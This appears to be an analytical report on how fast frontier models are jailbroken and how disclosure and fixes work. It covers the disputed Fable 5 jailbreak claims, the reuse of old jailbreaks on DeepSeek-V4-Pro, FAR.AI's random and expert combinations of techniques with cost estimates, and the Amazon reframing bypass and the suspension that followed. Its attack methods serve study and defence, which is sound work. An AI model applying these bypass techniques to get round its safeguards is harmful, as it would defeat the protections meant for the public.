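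A day after Fable 5's release, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" the model using several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with a text that was supposedly the model's system prompt. Anthropic has not confirmed that the text is genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

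SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply. The company said that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. According to Anthropic, the strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so they still work when the model's refusals fail.

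Anthropic also examined the screenshots and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Opus 4.8 might have produced the answers that Fable 5 did not, because questions to Fable 5 about sensitive subjects may be switched to the older model.

Neither side published enough to settle the matter. Outsiders can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote an answer or how many attempts it took. Anthropic can check its own records, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content, though an attack that fools the classifiers may also be hard to find in a review.

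Some commentators ignored the dispute. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. One of his readers doubted that the bypass meant much, because Pliny seemed to have needed a whole set of tricks and experience that most users lack.

The public evidence suggests that Pliny got past some of Fable 5's refusals within about a day, but it doesn't show that Pliny beat the classifiers. Fable 5 probably belongs in the table with a window of one day if "broken" means that a model says something it should have refused to say. Pliny's claim doesn't meet a stricter definition that requires someone to have obtained serious help with a weapon.

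Later tests can't show what happened in June, because the system has since changed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with a US government directive and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. At the end of July, FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it had probably tested the newer version.

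### Old attacks on new models

An attack that worked on one model may also work on its successor, because the two often have similar training and share some safeguards. Attackers can keep a collection of old jailbreaks and try them all on release day. If one works, breaking the new model takes no longer than running the collection.

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest example. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model blocked all their plain requests for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request, and using it took about 15 minutes.

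The researchers also developed two attacks, each with a success rate of 99.6%. One used a false claim of authority and took about 45 minutes to develop. The other took about two and a half hours to develop and put misleading text at the start of the model's own answer, which requires more control than an ordinary chat window gives. Across the three attacks, the success rate was between 98% and 100% in every subject area. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, although jailbreaks sometimes weaken a model's answers.

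*Security Stress Test* doesn't give the number of requests or explain who judged the answers. But a rate of 99.6% implies at least about 220 requests, and a judge would have to be wrong very often to make a robust model appear to fail this badly. The researchers sent all the requests through DeepSeek's official service, so the result also covers any filters the company used there.

This case also shows that the measured window may reflect when a test was published rather than when the model became vulnerable. *Limitations & Safety (2026)*, a web page about the model, noted three days after the release that no independent red-team results had appeared. FAR.AI published its results about two weeks later, so the window was roughly 17 days by the usual definition. But the successful jailbreak was older than the model, so the model was already vulnerable at release unless DeepSeek changed its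 safeguards between the release and the test.

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model failed every test. The researchers published their report 11 days after R1's release, but that interval is weak evidence of how hard the model was to break.

Developers can make attacks inherited from earlier models much less useful. 0DIN, which runs a jailbreak bounty programme, tested a catalogue of known attacks on three Anthropic models and counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished, but the fall from 91 is still large.

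An attacker needs only one working jailbreak. Suppose someone has 200 old jailbreaks and each has a 2% chance of surviving an update. If those chances were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one survived. In practice they are not independent, because a good fix can block a whole family of similar attacks. Replaying old attacks before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, is therefore an easy way to avoid the most embarrassing failures.

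A fix can also be temporary or incomplete. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises the account of a security researcher who worked with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked the reports as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, the researcher retried one of the two and found that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts. This is one person's account, and he says that Anthropic did not answer his messages. If it is right, a newly released Claude model could be vulnerable to an attack that Anthropic believed it had already blocked.

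### The autumn 2026 releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). Astra was an obvious target because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against cyber misuse.

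There seems to be no well-documented public claim that anyone broke Astra in its first days. This may be because Astra is harder to break, which would fit OpenAI's test results. But the lack of a public claim doesn't mean there were no jailbreaks to find, since OpenAI's own automated searches found some.

The best evidence for Fable 5.1 comes from a systematic test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses the same attacks and judges for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. This makes the comparison fairer than one based on public announcements by different attackers, but the paper doesn't record how soon after release the first attack worked.

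### Who reports a break, and who stays silent

Most of the claims in the table come from people who benefit from making them. NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX, Promptfoo and Adversa AI all sell security products or services, and work on a famous new model attracts more attention than work on an obscure one. Pliny had more than 100,000 followers on X, according to apurvns.pages.dev. These claimants have a reason to publish quickly, choose requests that are likely to succeed, and exaggerate modest results. That doesn't make their claims false, and several included enough detail for the developer to check them.

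Companies that attack new models have much less reason to publish failures than successes. Suppose 20 companies attack a model on its release day, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. On average, two companies would succeed and 18 would fail, but anyone who read only the announced successes would think the model was easy to break.

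The table has the same bias. It lists mostly models that somebody claimed to have broken, and largely omits models that resisted attack for months or that nobody attacked, so averaging its windows would not give the typical time to break a new model.

Other gaps in the record make the time between a model's release and its first jailbreak look longer than it is. Criminals who find a working jailbreak would rather use it than announce it. OpenAI's bounty requires people who report a jailbreak to keep it confidential, so more successes may go unpublished as bounties grow. This could partly explain why there is no claim about Astra.

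Findings from testers who don't sell security products are more convincing, but they rarely include a useful date. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn conversations where the model acted as an agent. Because OpenAI supplied the requests, the institute could not have picked easy ones. This failure was far more serious than a petrol bomb recipe, but the institute tests in partnership with developers, so its findings don't show how soon an ordinary attacker would have succeeded.

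FAR.AI's leaderboard reports failed attacks as well as successful ones. The group built a toolkit from known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. A model vulnerable to such an attack was probably breakable on its release day, whether or not anyone reported a jailbreak then.

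## Has breaking a model become faster or slower?

Skilled attackers now need much longer to break the best-defended models on some subjects. But for most major models, someone still claims to have succeeded within days of release, much as in 2022. In July 2026, a search costing less than $60 could still find a working jailbreak for one leading model.

The exploitation window measures calendar time, while expert effort measures the hours a skilled attacker works. Money matters most when a program searches for attacks, because the attacker then pays mainly for computing power and access to the model.

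These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the first person to attack a model starts a day after its release and breaks it in ten minutes. The window from release to first break is about 24 hours. When its successor comes out, 50 skilled people start attacking it immediately, and the fastest breaks it in seven hours. The window has shrunk from about 24 hours to seven, although breaking the successor took 42 times as much work.

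If someone published a free program that found the same jailbreak overnight and cost $50 to run, breaking the model would now take almost no expert effort and little money, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Calendar time

The dated public claims don't show that the time from release to first break has shrunk. It was already less than a day for ChatGPT in 2022, and nobody seems to have claimed publicly that they broke GPT-6 Astra.

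How many days it takes to break a model also depends on how many people attack it. A famous model attracts many attackers on its first day and will probably be broken quickly even if its safeguards are strong, while an obscure one may go unbroken for months because nobody tries.

"Exploitation window" comes from software security, where it usually means the time between a flaw becoming public and criminals first using it. For AI models, it means the time from the release of the whole product to a public demonstration of a jailbreak, often by someone who intends no harm. A shrinking window for software flaws would therefore be little evidence about how quickly models are jailbroken.

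Anyone can copy the text of a published jailbreak and use it, whereas someone who reads about a software flaw often still has to write a program that exploits it. The time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use can also be negative, if criminals use the flaw before anyone has disclosed it. The closest equivalent for AI is a jailbreak that is older than the model it breaks, like the one FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

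A good software patch removes the flaw from every copy that receives the update, but when an AI company blocks the exact text of a jailbreak, attackers can often adapt the idea behind it. For FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assumed that companies had already blocked widely shared prompts, so they mostly took the underlying techniques from public sources and wrote new versions.

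It is also unclear how serious a jailbreak must be to count as breaking a model. Anthropic points out that no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is working with others in the industry on a common rating system. Without one, the times to break recorded for two models may refer to breaks of very different severity.

### Expert effort

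The best evidence that some models have become harder to break comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In December 2025 it published a comparison of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

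The expert only had to find and apply an already public weakness to break the earlier system, while the later one required a new jailbreak. Ten minutes is a fair estimate of how long an attack took an expert at the time, but it leaves out the work of discovering the weakness. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore comes from comparing the time to reuse a known weakness with the time to develop a new jailbreak.

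Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. If they came from different developers, the gap may reflect a difference between companies rather than progress over time. Even among recent releases, the institute found that some systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.

The time needed to break a model also depended heavily on the subject of the request. One model took much longer to break for biological misuse than for other kinds of harmful request, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were broken about as quickly as the least protected closed models.

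The institute found almost no relationship between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097), so developers can't expect attacks to get harder just because their models get more capable. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. In recent tests by FAR.AI and others, these companies' current safeguards were much more robust than their earlier ones.

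The best-defended systems have therefore not become quicker to break, at least when measured by expert effort in biology. But not all developers have made this progress. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in spring 2026, an old jailbreak took about 15 minutes to use, not much longer than the institute's expert had needed for the easier of its two systems. The easiest models to break remain about as easy as before, and the gap between them and the hardest seems to have widened.

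### Why the 2026 tests don't continue the series

The institute has since tested two of OpenAI's models for cyber misuse:

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Inside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes | Not stated |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Not stated |
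| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours" | Extensive |

The six-hour figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and describes a version whose safeguards OpenAI later tried to improve with several changes. The institute could not check whether the final setup worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. Nobody has published how long the same experts would have needed to break the version that customers received.

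The institute broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, even though OpenAI strengthened the system between rounds. "Within hours" could mean two hours or ten, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

Safeguards may have kept improving after 2025 even though the table doesn't show it, because the subject changed from biology to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is harder to protect because so much legitimate work resembles an attack. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples of dangerous use, it caught 94.8% of them in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. It missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber examples, so an expert would probably need less time to find a gap there. Six hours in cybersecurity could therefore be a better result for the defender than seven hours in biology.

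Testers with special access can also achieve much more in an hour than an ordinary customer can. For GPT-5.6, the testers had grey-box access much like that of OpenAI's private testers. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes and versions of its models without certain guardrails. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

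Testers also get faster with practice. After several rounds against one company's safeguards, they know which approaches are promising, so a later jailbreak may take less time even if the defences have improved.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but also inconvenience some harmless users. The institute still developed universal jailbreaks in only hours. This suggests blocking more requests doesn't by itself keep out a well-informed expert, though it may stop many less skilled attackers. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer than the seven hours its expert took to develop a similar attack on the better-defended biology system.

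To measure properly whether models have become faster or slower to break, the same team would have to attack each new model with the same access, requests and standard of success. Even then, the team's growing experience would be hard to separate from changes in the models.

### No hours for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's system card doesn't add a figure to this series. It reports no test of Astra's safeguards by the UK institute. Four private red-teaming organisations found no qualifying jailbreak, but the card doesn't give the number of hours they spent. It gives refusal rates instead, which are hard to convert into the effort needed to break the model.

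On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak prompts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. If attempts were independent and had the same odds, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per success against Sol and 12 against Astra. The extra attempts could take only a few minutes, but a determined attacker would write new prompts, which could take much longer.

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These results don't show how long an expert would need to get past Astra's safeguards.

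Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring the effort needed to break a model. An automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and can change its strategy after reading each answer. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other protections used in its products.

### What a jailbreak costs

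FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates robustness in monetary terms. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and unusual encodings. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations, mostly at random, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500 from the same blocks.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. AI models generated the requests, and the researchers selected and revised them. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed. The other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

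Sending every request with every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tested each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of those in one area, they tested it on 24 new requests in that area. If it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72 requests. FAR.AI applied its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak only in this last round.

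| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert designs | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic added the new classifier to Fable 5.

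A difference of more than a hundredfold is too large for small flaws in the method to explain. The security company F5 (2026) provides some support for the order in its own August ranking, which put Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

Expertise makes an attack much cheaper. About one in 16 random combinations of techniques was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the expert's designs. Someone who knows which techniques work well together would usually need only one or two tries. The $58 estimate therefore applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but little expertise.

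FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every area. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and none of the expert's 500 designs qualified in biology.

### How strict was the test?

An automated grader labeled each attack a success or a failure. FAR.AI's red teamers checked 600 of its labels and agreed with 89%. The grader labeled 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes.

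This makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the missed successes were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of real successes, the same attack would score about 67% and would not count.

The errors can't have been spread quite so evenly, because the expert's designs included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the leaderboard probably still makes models look safer in biology than they are. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also have answered some of the harmful requests, because their zeros mean only that no combination passed FAR.AI's test for working reliably across an area.

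Random sampling can also miss jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The $14,000 estimate is the cost of finding one by random search, and someone who already knew where to look might pay much less.

The leaderboard also excludes attacks that learn from the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues consider particularly effective against well-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced one such attack, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left it out because running it for every request would have cost too much.

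This helps explain why the two organisations reached different results on the same models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the institute found them for GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 system within hours. OpenAI had changed its safeguards after the institute's tests, which may account for part of the difference. The institute's experts could also invent attacks outside FAR.AI's collection, and with GPT-5.6 they had inside information.

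At the $520 an hour that Anthropic calculated for its top bounty, six hours of expert work would cost about $3,100. That is far below $14,000, so hiring a good attacker may be cheaper than random search against a strong model. The comparison is rough because few people have the necessary skill, and the institute's hours for successful attacks do not include years of training.

### Are jailbreaks getting cheaper?

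FAR.AI made one comparison over time, using the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on its successor, Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks the expert found in biology fell from ten to none. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. The new release was therefore safer in biology but not harder to break in general.

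FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Its method can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models are harder to break, because both generations received the best possible score. It tested only one Gemini model. There is no basis yet for saying that jailbreaking has become harder or easier across the industry.

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that doesn't show what a jailbreak costs an attacker either, because an attacker can stop after the first success. The price also depends on which costs are included. FAR.AI's $58 figure leaves out the cost of building the toolkit, which it assumes the attacker already has. Once somebody shares such a toolkit, each further attack becomes cheaper even if the models don't change.

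FAR.AI says it will add new models to the leaderboard and revise its attacks as methods improve. Repeating the original attacks on later models would show how well each resists the same techniques. Updating the attacks would give a better estimate of the current danger, but a change in price could then come from the models or the attacks.

### Attackers can choose the easiest target

An attacker who gives up on Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, so FAR.AI argues that safety depends heavily on the least-defended of the advanced models. This is a good argument when both models can do what the attacker needs, but it is weaker when only the best-defended model can.

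An attacker can also wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. In December 2025 the UK institute reported, using outside data, that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. Once an open-weight model catches up, an attacker can remove its refusals cheaply and without the developer's knowledge. The institute therefore describes strong safeguards as a way to gain time, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". For example, if a closed model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals may have only a few months to fix them before an open-weight model can find them too.

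## What happens once a break is reported?

A reported jailbreak should go through six stages: submission, reproduction, severity rating, fix, retest and disclosure. Software companies have handled security flaws in much the same way for decades. AI companies are still working out most of the stages, and in June 2026 a dispute over one report took a leading model offline for 19 days.

### Submission and reproduction

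Someone who finds a jailbreak may have trouble reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they cannot explain how they got it and receive no acknowledgement.

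In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out screenshots showing that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. By August 2026 xAI had sent only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers and has contacts at others. Even so, in his experience, companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

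Once a report reaches the right team, the developer repeats the attack to confirm that it works. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends also trying variants of the attack and testing it on other companies' models. If it works on those too, their developers need to be warned. The attacker has gained little if a weaker model gives the same help without a jailbreak.

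### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The jailbreaker Pliny publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5 the next day, but a private report from Amazon researchers had much greater consequences.

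Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. The Trump administration heard about this partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*. Kahn says nobody has explained why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. US law treats giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

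Anthropic complied but disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the company called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic also complained that the evidence was only verbal. It probably meant the evidence the government had shown it, because it had apparently already sent a copy of the research to an outside expert.

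The government has said little in public about its reasons, but it attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also says that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

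That reasoning is incomplete, because it would apply to any model with any jailbreak. The adversary's potential gain matters much more. The order also left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which finds and patches software flaws in a similar way. The decision may also have been partly political. Kahn cites an Axios report in which only one unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of outside expert had annoyed the administration.

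On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### Was it a jailbreak?

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She read the research at Anthropic's request. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

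Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the experiment. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused, but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

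Moussouris doesn't consider this a way around the safeguards. People who defend computer systems need a model that can fix flaws, explain why the fixes matter and check that they work. She argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the experiment sound more serious. The two accounts are compatible, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. The same script would also work for an attacker against an unfixed system.

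The disagreement is mainly about what the safeguards should have blocked. Fable 5 refused a request, then did much of the same work when the researchers described it differently. Anthropic accepts that this was a bypass, but says the work fell within its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Moussouris thinks the model should have done the work when the researchers first asked.

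Anthropic and Moussouris agree that the danger was small. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, naming several other models that could do this kind of review. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the research, so their letter is better evidence about those models than about Amazon's experiment.

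Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the same Department of Commerce, tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

On this evidence, Amazon had found a real but minor bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's result was probably more worrying. CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably considered the institute's jailbreak too narrow to count as universal.

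### How severe is a jailbreak?

Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

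Evaluators score a jailbreak on four criteria. CNAS proposed a similar set a few days earlier:

| Anthropic's criterion | What it measures | Closest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different tasks or targets it works on | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | None |
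| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Diffusion |

CNAS has a fourth criterion, depth, which measures whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic does not score depth separately.

The sum of the four scores gives an initial level. Evaluators may raise this level, for example if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

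One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find this flaw, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing. The same jailbreak would have rated higher in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool could find the flaw.

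A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it, because other tools catch up. This makes sense for one attacker choosing between tools. But if two equally capable models have the same weakness, each developer could excuse its own by pointing to the other's model and saying that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new.

The Amazon finding's rating depends heavily on the first criterion, capability gain. The request was simple and is now public, so it would probably score high for ease and discoverability. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, there was little or no capability gain, and the finding might be only CJS-0. If the government had evidence that Fable 5 found flaws other models could not, the rating could be much higher. Anthropic wrote the scale after this dispute, and the scale favours its side, so a rating from someone else would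 be more convincing. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and rate jailbreaks themselves.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's system to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The clearest difference from Anthropic's draft is that the Forum's proposal comes from an industry body rather than from one developer and its partners. Anthropic's draft is also limited to cybersecurity, whereas Ferreira presents the Forum's proposal more broadly, as a rating system for new AI models.

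Bounty programmes already use their own scales. 0DIN uses one, also modelled on CVSS, to sort and score hundreds of submissions a month. Until developers agree on one system, a jailbreak that one company gives its top rating may get little attention from another.

### Fixes and what they cost

A developer can retrain a classifier, update the model or restrict who may use it. Retraining a classifier is often the most practical first step because the classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can replace it without changing how the model answers other users.

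Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic retrained a classifier. The company first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what content to block and what to let through. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still caught dangerous requests and let more harmless ones through.

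Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But an attacker can repeat a request, so even a small chance of success per attempt can add up. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this kind of damage, and had also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Both claims may be right if a fix that gets in defenders' way doesn't count as meaningful.

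Even a small increase in false alarms can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a coding assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 come from attackers. A stricter classifier catches nine of the 10 instead of five, but it blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Each day it blocks four more harmful requests and about 1,000 more harmless ones. This may be worth it if those four requests could cause a disaster, but not if the attackers could get the same help from another model.

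Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. The retrained classifier, announced on 7 August, reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to another model by about 85%. The classifier still blocks much professional research, such as virology and drug development.

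The developer can update the model by training it to refuse the new attack without relying on a classifier. This can help when a classifier misses an attack, but it can also change the model's other behaviour, so the developer has more to retest.

Developers can also act against accounts. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse after the event, which can reveal an attack the classifiers missed. But banning an account leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Companies can instead limit the most dangerous abilities to people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and plans similar access for biologists. This would let it keep strict classifiers for the public without blocking every professional, but attackers will then try to fool the checks.

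Opinions differ on how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has defended its lack of a reporting programme by saying that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to solve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier supports their claim for one technique, but it doesn't show that companies can fix the underlying weakness quickly.

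### Why nobody can recall open weights

All these fixes require the developer to control the system. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier, every user got the new one because every request passes through servers that run Anthropic's safeguards. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a complete copy and can keep using it without contacting the developer again.

The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it and can keep the old one indefinitely. Removing the original from a download site doesn't delete the copies people already have, which they can share. New classifiers and account bans don't help either, because the copies don't run on the developer's servers.

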